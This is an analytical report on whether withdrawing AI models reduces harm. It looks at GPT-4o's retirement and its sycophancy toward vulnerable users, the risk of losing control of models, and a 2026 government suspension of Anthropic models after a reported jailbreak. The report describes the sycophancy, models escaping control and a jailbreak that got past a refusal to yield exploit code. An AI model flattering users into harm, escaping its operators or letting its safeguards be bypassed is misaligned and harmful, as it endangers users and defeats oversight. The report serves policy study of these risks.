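*Suicide in Sri Lanka 1975–2012* notes that the effect of a restriction depends on how determined people are and how deadly the old and new methods are. These predictors can work against each other, so a determined group that finds only a poor substitute may do less harm than a casual group that finds a better one. People misuse AI for different reasons, so withdrawing a model could stop many who act on a whim but hardly any who make money from their attacks.

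AI differs most from the physical cases in how easily people can switch, because software costs almost nothing to copy. Someone has to manufacture and deliver every dose of heroin, so if demand jumps, dealers may run short or raise their prices until new supplies arrive. Evans and colleagues found smaller increases in heroin deaths where the drug had been less available. In contrast, a million people can download the same open-weight model from almost anywhere with an internet connection.

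Running the model still takes computing power, so a sudden rush of users could slow hosting companies' services or raise their prices. This is a much weaker barrier than having no local dealer. The gas and pesticide cases therefore probably overstate how many determined misusers would give up after losing an AI model. Booters and darknet markets are a better guide to what those people would do.

Removing one option can reduce or increase harm, depending on how harmful its substitute is. Switching to a weaker model is like switching to a less deadly pesticide, while switching to an equally capable model without safeguards is more like switching to heroin.

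How quickly attackers recover depends on how far ahead the withdrawn model was. If an equally good rival is already on sale, they can recover even faster than the booters' customers did. Otherwise, they have to wait for another model to catch up, which usually takes months.

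## Harms that grow with the number of users

The argument against withdrawal is usually about deliberate misuse, where an attacker needs only one working model. But models also harm people when nobody intends it, for example by giving bad health advice or agreeing with a user's delusions. The number of people harmed this way depends on how many people use each model and how it behaves.

Williams and colleagues point out this problem in cases where developers weaken their safeguards because a rival's are weaker. A second company that starts offering a model that gives dangerous advice exposes its own users to a new risk without making the first company's users any safer. Structural risks, which arise as AI changes the institutions around it, might also grow with each additional deployment.

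### Equal ability, unequal harm

The formula in "How to calculate the change in risk" also works for accidents if n is the number of users and p is the share of them that a model harms. Suppose model A has a million users and seriously harms one in 10,000 of them each month, or 100 people. Model B is just as good at writing and programming but harms one in 20,000. If A is withdrawn, the number harmed falls to 50 a month even if every user moves to B (a diversion share of 100%). If B instead harms three in 10,000, withdrawing A increases the number of people harmed once more than a third of A's users move to B.

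Tests of ability don't distinguish between these two cases. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares versions of GPT-5 from August and October 2025. On difficult conversations about mental health, the score for giving the kind of answer OpenAI wanted rose from 27% to 93%. On conversations in which the user seemed emotionally dependent on the chatbot, it rose from 51% to 98%. These figures show how much seven weeks of further work can change a model's behavior, but not how often ordinary users get a bad answer, because OpenAI picked conversations that models tend to handle badly.

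### The retirement of GPT-4o

The best-documented withdrawal involving accidental harm is OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI released the model in May 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). Many users loved its warmth, but it also tended to flatter and agree with them, which researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* explains why the company rolled back an especially flattering update in April 2025.

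By early 2026 OpenAI faced several lawsuits. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that a California judge consolidated 13 cases about ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) counts eight suits that blame GPT-4o's overly affirming answers. A support group, the Human Line Project, had collected about 300 cases of chatbot-related delusions, most of them involving GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 15 months, so it would probably appear in most such cases even if it were no worse than its rivals.

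OpenAI first removed GPT-4o on August 7, 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Users protested, and within days the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In September, OpenAI began testing a system that could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, according to a statement by Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, quoted in Willison (2025). This kept GPT-4o available but out of some of the conversations where it was most likely to do harm.

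On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced the final retirement of GPT-4o. It said that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help that GPT-4o's users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits. But The Wall Street Journal, as cited by The Decoder, reported that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that the model's potential for harm was difficult to contain and that they preferred to move users to safer alternatives.

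The 0.1% of ChatGPT users who chose GPT-4o amounted to about 100,000 people a day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Decoder reported that the number could be in the hundreds of thousands. The share must have been higher among people who were able to choose GPT-4o, since OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

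### Where GPT-4o's users went

OpenAI chose the substitute for people who stayed with ChatGPT. Its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* explains that existing conversations continue on newer models by default and customized chatbots move automatically to the closest equivalent. But the users most at risk may have valued the behavior that endangered them.

Some users found ways to keep GPT-4o after OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT. OpenAI left the model available through its API, which lets programmers build it into their own software, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that users were setting up their own versions. Eastern Eye describes a woman who moved her AI companion to a platform she had created and found that it felt different. People who left for homemade versions presumably lost the protection of the switching system, which OpenAI had built into ChatGPT. Their version may also have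 differed from the one they missed, because four days after the retirement OpenAI removed the API version that tracked the one in ChatGPT. The newest version left dated from November 2024.

Researchers have studied the Keep4o movement, in which users campaigned to save GPT-4o, but nobody has estimated a diversion share. Wu collected 61,846 #keep4o posts from X, published between August 2025 and March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by topic. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives. An earlier study, *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026), examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts over nine days in August 2025 and also found few stories of moving to another service. Lai suggests that users saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they fought to get it back instead of trying to recreate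 it elsewhere. Neither study shows that few people switched, because those who had happily moved on had little reason to post under that hashtag.

*GPT-4o Community Impact Survey* (Duchesne and Xu, 2025) covers 645 responses from December 2025, when GPT-4o was still available to paying customers. Among current users with a disability or health condition, 90% had looked for a replacement for the help GPT-4o gave them with it. About 95% of those had not found an adequate one, having tried Gemini, Grok, Claude and GPT-5, among others. Another 129 respondents had already left ChatGPT, and 80% of them gave the automatic switching between models as their main reason. The switching was meant to protect vulnerable users, but it apparently drove some of them to services where OpenAI could no longer do so. Duchesne and Xu belong to the Keep4o community and recruited respondents through its hashtag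 and a forum for complaints about ChatGPT, so their percentages don't describe GPT-4o's users in general.

### What the loss did to them

Losing a model can hurt people who depend on it. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed an emotional attachment to GPT-4o, and some users described its removal as the death of a friend. In Duchesne and Xu's survey, 70% of current users said their sleep, stress or wellbeing had worsened since August 2025, a period that covers both the first removal and the automatic switching.

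*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence. The researchers compiled 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, including the August removal of GPT-4o, and had enough data to model 19. For these they gathered 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after. They used software to classify each one for signs of distress, then compared the daily rates of distress after each change with the earlier trend, using unrelated forums to account for wider changes in mood.

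On average, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10% when a change took effect. The odds rose by 6% for stress and 11.5% for suicidal thoughts, though the uncertainty range for suicidal thoughts included no increase. Changes that removed something users needed to continue the relationship had worse immediate effects than milder ones, and loneliness rose more when the company gave no practical help with the transition.

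The increase in stress seems to have been temporary. It shrank by about 0.4% a day and at that rate would disappear in roughly two weeks, but the study followed users for no longer than that. The study also measured language rather than diagnoses or suicide attempts. Software that looks for particular words and phrases might misclassify talk of a chatbot's "death" as a sign that the writer is suicidal. Apart from complete losses of access, Do and colleagues included only changes that had visibly upset users, so a typical update probably causes less distress.

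The way a company withdraws a model may also affect how much users are harmed. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines posts in five Reddit communities about the end of relationships with chatbots. Users who thought a change was reversible got stuck trying to fix it, while those who had chosen to end the relationship found more closure. OpenAI's reversal in August may therefore have made the final retirement harder to accept, because users had seen that protest could work. Do and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people felt less loss if they were warned before an AI interaction ended. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice of the final retirement.

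### Whether harm fell

None of these studies measured whether fewer people came to harm after GPT-4o's retirement. The closest evidence is a comparison of the models' answers in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 responses to serious mental health situations. They found 39% fewer undesirable answers from the October version of GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in conversations about problems such as psychosis, 42% fewer in those where users seemed emotionally dependent, and 52% fewer in those about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI ran the comparison itself, and pairs of experts agreed on only 71–77% of their ratings.

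An outside test gave a more mixed result. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, ran 14 scripted conversations five times each with GPT-4o and two newer OpenAI models, and had an automated system score the answers out of 10. The models scored about the same on empathy. GPT-5-mini, the newest of the three, was better than GPT-4o at recognizing a crisis (9.2 against 8.4) but slightly worse at avoiding unsafe advice (9.3 against 9.7). The differences were larger in some conversations. When a child began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o's score for recognizing the crisis was 3.6, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. In a conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored two points lower than GPT-4o on safe advice.

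GPT-5-mini is a small model, and paying customers who lost GPT-4o mostly moved to larger ones. The test also used scripted user messages, so it could not show whether a model gradually deepens a user's delusion.

If the newer models did reduce harm, most of the benefit probably came before February 2026, because nearly all users had already left GPT-4o by then. Many left when OpenAI changed the default in August, but they moved to the version of GPT-5 that later scored 27% on the mental health test, so even this larger move may not have helped much until the October update.

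The retirement could still have mattered if the remaining users were at unusually high risk. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Among 100,000 typical users, that would be 150 people a week, and the proportion was probably higher among those who had stayed with GPT-4o for emotional support. Some of them may have been better off with GPT-4o. One man told The Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of a suicide attempt.

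OpenAI could investigate this better than anyone else by comparing signs of crisis in former GPT-4o users' conversations before and after the model was retired. The comparison would still miss people who stopped using OpenAI's products.

### Losing control of a model

Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't stop it, can also happen without a malicious user. Williams and colleagues use the example of a model with a hypothetical 1% chance of causing such an event, and point out that two such models could double the probability. If the two risks are independent, the chance that neither model causes a loss of control is 0.99 × 0.99, or 98.01%, so the total risk is 1.99%. Withdrawing one model would cut that risk nearly in half, to 1%, even though an equally capable model remains.

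The benefit shrinks if people then use the other model more. Suppose every task is another opportunity for something to go wrong, and the two models start with equal use. If 70% of the withdrawn model's use moves to the other, the remaining risk is 1 − 0.99^1.7, or about 1.69%. If all of it moves, the risk returns to its original 1.99%. The additional use would matter less if the danger came mainly from a few high-stakes tasks that people were already giving to both models.

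The two models may also share a flaw, because developers train their models in similar ways. A method that gives one model a dangerous goal could do the same to another. If all of the risk comes from a shared flaw, either both models would cause a disaster or neither would, and the total risk is 1% with or without the second model. If about half of each model's risk does, the total is about 1.5%, and withdrawing one model removes a third of it.

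Williams and colleagues worry that the risks instead compound. Several models that escaped control might amplify each other's harmful behavior, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to stop. If the interaction of two models adds a separate 0.5% chance of disaster, the total rises to about 2.5%, and withdrawing either model removes 60% of it.

| Assumption | Risk with both models | Risk after withdrawing one | Reduction |
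|---|---|---|---|
| Independent risks, use of the other model unchanged | 1.99% | 1.00% | 50% |
| Risk grows with use, 70% of use moves | 1.99% | 1.69% | 15% |
| Risk grows with use, all use moves | 1.99% | 1.99% | 0% |
| Half of each model's risk comes from a shared flaw | 1.50% | 1.00% | 33% |
| All of the risk comes from a shared flaw | 1.00% | 1.00% | 0% |
| Interaction adds a 0.5% risk | 2.48% | 1.00% | 60% |

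The share of the risk that a withdrawal removes also depends on the number of models. With ten independent models at 1% each, the total risk is 9.6%, and withdrawing one lowers it to 8.6%. The absolute reduction is almost the same as with two models, but it is about a tenth of the total.

These figures apply only if the withdrawn model stops running. A developer that ends customers' access can keep using the model for its own research, perhaps with fewer restrictions than it placed on the public, and the risk from that use remains. Moving customers to a newer model could also reduce one of the two kinds of harm while increasing the other. The newer model may respond better to a suicidal user, but if it is more capable, it may also be harder to control.

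## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. Its older models and its competitors' models stayed online. Anthropic objected that several of those models could already do what had alarmed the government. This objection is premise 1 of the argument against withdrawal. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

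### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like hacking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block any request that did not look clearly safe, including many harmless ones.

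Researchers at Amazon, which runs Anthropic's models on its cloud and has invested at least $13 billion in the company, tested these safeguards within days. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, read their report at Anthropic's request. According to her account in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the researchers asked three Claude models to review open-source code with known flaws. Fable 5 refused at first, but after several manual steps they got it to produce scripts that could test whether a repair worked. Anthropic's description sounds more serious. The company says that Fable 5 identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

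On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the jailbreak. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other developers. At least five other companies contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

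Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to get Anthropic to pull Fable 5 voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic didn't, and at 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department directive requiring a license before it could give any foreign national access to either model, including those in the United States or on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for all users, three and a half days after Fable 5 became available.

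### The government's reasons

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The letter cited a rule about items that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve, and that it applied a rule about certain countries to foreigners from every country. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds that the models' reported capabilities give a factual basis for the worry about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide license requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Lawyers also doubt that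 letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing in part that Commerce had exceeded its authority.

Officials told journalists more than Commerce had put in the letter. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. According to CyberScoop, the reasoning was that if American researchers could get past the safeguards, foreign adversaries could too. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used the same jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

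An administration official also told Axios that the directive covered only Anthropic because other companies' models did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set, and so were not national security threats. The government's claim about comparability was therefore the opposite of Anthropic's. CyberScoop notes that the directive left out OpenAI's Daybreak, which also finds and repairs vulnerabilities.

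The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the suspension. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the planned release several times without hearing an objection. But officials already distrusted Anthropic. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration had threatened it with export controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. Anthropic cut off that company's access. The Washington Post, as cited by Herrera and Nolan, reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. This would help explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak. Some critics suspected political revenge, since Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon over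 military use of its models. Sacks denied any connection.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the directive "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he referred questions about the analysis to CAISI, the government's AI testing center, and confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the decision. If CAISI compared Fable 5 with rival models, it may not have published the results. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations of AI models.

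### Anthropic's replication test

Anthropic said on June 12 that other public models could find the same flaws, and that they could do so without any bypass. It then spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon, and published the outcome on June 30. It named three models that could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report: its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. For the one demonstration of an exploit, Anthropic reported that every model it tested could reproduce what Fable 5 had done. It named eight:

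| Developer | Models that reproduced the exploit demonstration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three versions of Claude Opus (4.6, 4.7 and 4.8), Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.7 |

If the test was sound, an attacker who wanted this kind of help lost nothing when Fable 5 was withdrawn. The remaining models were more convenient, because the attacker could skip the steps that Amazon's researchers had needed with Fable 5. In the formula from "How to calculate the change in risk", p_B was at least as high as p_A, so the withdrawal could lower the risk only if some attackers gave up.

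The test has several weaknesses. Anthropic didn't give success rates or say how many attempts each model needed, so a model that succeeded once in twenty tries could count the same as one that succeeded every time. The flaws were already known, and descriptions of them may have been in some models' training data, which would make these flaws easier to find than new ones. The test also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, and they might have obtained more by using the same method on a harder target.

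Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. Outside experts agreed with Anthropic, though Moussouris got the report from the company. On June 26, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, still described the jailbreak's severity as contested. It proposed that the government itself reproduce any reported jailbreak and try it on other developers' models before deciding how to respond. A public test of that kind in the second week of June could have settled much of this dispute within days.

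### What was comparable and what was not

In its post reporting the replication test, Anthropic also made a claim that seems to contradict the result. It wrote that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws "more effectively than any other model", and that this makes the model uniquely attractive to would-be attackers.

Both claims can be true, because Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do routine security work that many models do, while its safeguards still held back the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Hendrix (2026), in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that a user can give Mythos the whole Linux kernel, let it search for hours, and then ask for a complete working attack. Amazon did not claim to have made Fable 5 do this. Stamos said Mythos was probably the best model for finding bugs, but that its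 real strength was writing working exploits.

In April, AISI gave similar scores to GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an earlier model than Mythos 5, so those scores do not refute Anthropic's claim about Mythos 5.

Whether a comparable model remained therefore depends on what the attacker could have got out of Anthropic's models:

| Kind of access | Comparable models in June 2026 | What attackers lost |
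|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 with the bypass Amazon reported | Several, with no bypass needed | Almost nothing |
| Fable 5 with a jailbreak that unlocked all its hacking abilities | None, if Anthropic is right about Mythos 5 | The strongest tool, if anyone had found such a jailbreak |
| Mythos 5 as a vetted partner | None, if Anthropic is right | Little, unless a partner misused or leaked its access |

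### The best case for the directive

The best argument for the directive is that it guarded against the risk of a worse jailbreak. Fable 5 contained the same model as Mythos 5, so only its safeguards kept the public from the most capable hacking tool on the market. Outsiders had found a way past some of those safeguards in two days. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, adds that AISI took hours to develop a jailbreak that worked in a single exchange and days to extend it to longer autonomous tasks. Anthropic maintained on June 30 that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but it expected someone eventually would.

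If attackers had a 10% chance each month of obtaining a jailbreak that exposed everything Mythos 5 could do, taking Fable 5 offline for 18 days would avoid a risk of about 6%. The weaker models still on sale would not cancel this benefit, because none of them could give attackers the same capabilities. Few people depended on Fable 5, also, because it had been released so recently. Stamos, who opposed the directive, said that withdrawing Opus 4.8 instead would have broken companies' systems worldwide.

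The insurance argument has two problems. First, the chance of a worse jailbreak already existed on June 9, when the government let the release go ahead, so the directive makes sense only if Amazon's report showed that the safeguards were much weaker than officials had believed. Anthropic says the report did not show this, because the bypass worked only on harmless requests that the classifiers block as a precaution. Second, an 18-day pause only delays the danger unless someone improves the safeguards in the meantime.

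Harvard Law Review raises another possible defense, based on distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a better model's answers. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this with Claude. If they did it with Fable 5, the capability lag would shrink, and attackers would sooner have a comparable open-weight model with safeguards they could remove. Withdrawing a model would slow this only while that model was ahead of the others the laboratories could already copy from. The concern is reasonable, but Harvard Law Review presents it as an argument Commerce might make in court, not as a reason Commerce had given.

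### The security experts' letter

Over the weekend after the shutdown, Stamos organized an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatures by Sunday evening, and SC Media later counted 126, including at least 26 current or former heads of information security. The signatories wrote that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities but "not uniquely good". They said GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models and Kimi 2.7 could do what Amazon had reported.

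The signatories also argued that the directive had hurt defenders more than attackers, because it had "taken the best models away from defenders". Moussouris, one of them, called on the government to restore access, including within Project Glasswing.

Zack Korman, a cofounder of the AI security company Embroidery, objected that the letter's statements contradict each other. He argued that if other models are about as good, defenders can use those and have lost little, but if defenders have lost the best tools, so have any attackers who could access them. Korman also noted that most defenders had never had access to Mythos. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who opposed the directive himself, complained that some signatories were playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

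Korman's objection is a good one, but it applies mainly to Fable 5. The model's classifiers were so strict that it would not help with basic defensive tasks, and security workers were joking about them on launch day. A defender who lost Fable 5 could move to Opus 4.8 for finding flaws and perhaps get more done. Stamos thought Fable 5 had looked promising for other defensive work, such as automating attack detection, but hardly anyone had had time to build it in.

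Mythos 5 was different because its users had passed Anthropic's checks and were using it to defend their own systems. Project Glasswing had about 200 members, and some used its models heavily. Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, had reportedly spent about a million dollars running Mythos on its own code. Few if any members were likely to be attackers, so cutting them off could prevent little misuse, and no other model could fully replace what they lost. It isn't clear whether they lost one Mythos model or both. Anthropic had said that its other models were unaffected, which should include Mythos Preview, but Axios' wording suggests that members had lost both.

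The letter's argument about defenders is therefore much stronger for Mythos 5 than for Fable 5, and the government's worry about jailbreaks applies only to Fable 5. On these grounds alone, Commerce could have restricted Fable 5, the public model, and left Mythos 5 available to its vetted partners. It did roughly this two weeks later, when it let approved organizations use Mythos 5 again but kept Fable 5 restricted. Restricting Mythos 5 in the first place made more sense if officials distrusted Anthropic's choice of partners.

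### What the traffic data show

*Quantitative Analysis*, an article about the suspension's effect on Anthropic's business, gives some evidence of where users went. It compares each developer's share of the tokens sent to models on the marketplace OpenRouter over four weeks. The volumes for Anthropic below are calculated from the shares and the totals.

| Week | Total traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) | GLM's reported share |
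|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2–8 | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 | 0% |
| June 9–15 | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 | 0% |
| June 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 | 4.7% |
| June 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 | 6.7% |

The article concludes that GLM, Z.ai's family of open-weight models, took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The data don't support the inference that users of a withdrawn closed model moved to an open-weight one.

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 around the same time. Stamos gave the release date as June 16, while *Quantitative Analysis* dates the announcement to June 16 and the release of the weights to June 17. The model was cheap and, by several accounts, the best open-weight model for programming, so it would have gained users even if Fable 5 had remained available.

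The daily figures in the same article partly separate the effect of losing Fable 5 from the effect of GLM-5.2's launch. Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, was already handling about 63 billion tokens a day on OpenRouter. If people who lost Fable 5 on Friday night had switched to Z.ai, its traffic should have risen over the next three days. Instead, it fell to 42 billion on Saturday and 36 billion on Sunday, and was only 50 billion on Monday. It jumped on Tuesday, when GLM-5.2 launched. Developers may have been waiting for something better than GLM-5.1, but the timing of the jump fits the launch much better than the loss of Fable 5.

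GLM's starting share of zero is also wrong, because the figures seem to include only GLM-5.2. GLM-5.1 handled 63 billion tokens a day in the first week, about 1.8% of the traffic. With both models included, GLM's share rose from about 1.8% to 7.2%.

How much share Anthropic lost on OpenRouter depends on the starting week. The article measures a drop of 3.1 points from the week of June 9, when Fable 5 was new and many people were trying it. Measured from the week before the launch, the drop is 1.5 points, even though Anthropic's traffic grew by about a fifth. Its older models stayed online throughout, so anyone who lost Fable 5 could go back to one of them, but OpenRouter's figures can't show how many did.

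Fable 5 did not have much traffic to divert. At its earlier share, Anthropic would have had about 5.5 trillion tokens in the launch week. It had about 0.4 trillion more than that, which would come to 0.8 trillion over a full week. GLM-5.2 was handling about 2.1 trillion a week by the end of June, so most of its traffic must have come from elsewhere. This estimate is rough because Fable 5 also took over some work from older Claude models.

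Even a clean measurement would cover only one marketplace's customers, who are mostly programmers, and would leave out people who use Claude through Anthropic's own app. It would also reveal nothing about misuse, because a token count looks the same whether a developer switches to save money or an attacker switches to avoid a ban. The difference matters because an attacker who did move to GLM-5.2 would have met weak safeguards, which barely hindered AISI's tests.

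Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study jailbreaks, so it could check whether accounts that had tried to misuse Fable 5 then tried the same thing with Opus 4.8. Its account of the episode includes no figures on this. Anthropic did say on June 12 that nobody had told it of a jailbreak that led to a harmful result. That is some evidence that little harm was under way, but it covers only three and a half days. Even if Anthropic had been certain to hear of every case, zero cases in that period would be compatible with as many as 15 in the next 18 days.

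Fable 5 had been available only briefly before the suspension, which limits what any study of attacks during the suspension can show. Attackers had hardly begun to use it, so there was little misuse to stop or displace. If the withdrawal prevented any misuse, it was mostly misuse that would have developed later.

### How the controls ended

US officials told Anthropic that they would lift the restrictions once it had dealt with their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The restrictions were first eased on June 26, when a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the list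 had more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote that his department had assessed the "diversion risks" and found appropriate safeguards in place. In export control, diversion means that a product ends up with a forbidden user, not that users move to a rival's model.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and began working with other companies on a common scale for jailbreak severity.

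*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists the conditions in Lutnick's final letter, which Reuters saw. Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to bring the restrictions back. On the first day, the government had heard the argument that other models could do the same and was not persuaded. None of the reported terms concerns rival models or suggests that the government later changed its mind, so the end of the controls can't count as an official finding that comparable models had made the withdrawal pointless.

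The suspension isn't evidence that withdrawing the models worked, either. The demand for a fix led to a stronger classifier, which Anthropic trained while the models were offline. But Anthropic might have trained it with Fable 5 still running if the company and officials had agreed on what the problem was. Sacks' account suggests that officials would have accepted this.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own test showed that Opus 4.8 can find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration, and Stamos said that it does this kind of work without refusing. A user who tries what Amazon's researchers tried will probably still get an answer, but from a different Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that the fix also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, and in July Moussouris still complained that such guardrails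 hinder defenders.

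## How safety frameworks and laws treat rivals' models

Anthropic's argument that other models could do the same work did not persuade the US government in June 2026. By then, several AI companies, including Anthropic, had written a version of that argument into their safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organizations with published frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six took competitors' models into account.

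| Developer | Version | What a rival's model can affect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | The safeguards a dangerous model needs |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | The safeguards a dangerous model needs |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Security against theft of the weights |
| Meta | February 2025 | Whether a model counts as a critical risk |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | How much ability a model is judged to add |
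| Amazon | February 2025 | Possibly, whether a model crosses a danger threshold |

Amazon's entry is uncertain because its framework compares a model with "existing tools, such as internet search", which may or may not include other AI models. Microsoft's comparison explicitly includes open-weight models.

The clauses that Williams and colleagues quote don't mention withdrawal, but permission to lower safeguards can have the same effect as permission to keep a model running. Suppose a company requires a model with dangerous hacking abilities to block 99% of harmful requests, and a new jailbreak reduces the figure to 90%. The company would have to fix the problem or take the model offline. If a rival's equally capable model blocks only 50%, the company could instead lower its requirement to 90% and keep the model online.

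Meta's test goes furthest in taking rivals' models into account. A model reaches Meta's "critical" threshold only if a particular catastrophe would not happen without that model. Under a literal reading, two equally dangerous models could each stay below the threshold because the other could enable the same catastrophe, and a model could drop below it when a rival released something similar. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

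### Anthropic's policy since February 2026

Anthropic's first safety policy, in 2023, allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in response to a competitor only in an "extreme emergency", and only after consulting governments. The policy's example was a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, Anthropic could consider lowering its safeguards whenever another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. If it lowered them, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

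Apart from that exception, Anthropic's promise did not depend on what others did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* replaced that version on February 24, 2026. Firstpost reports that Anthropic confirmed it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause" when a model's development outpaced its safety measures. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

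GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* identifies the policy's main justification as a collective action problem, in which the total risk depends on every leading developer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

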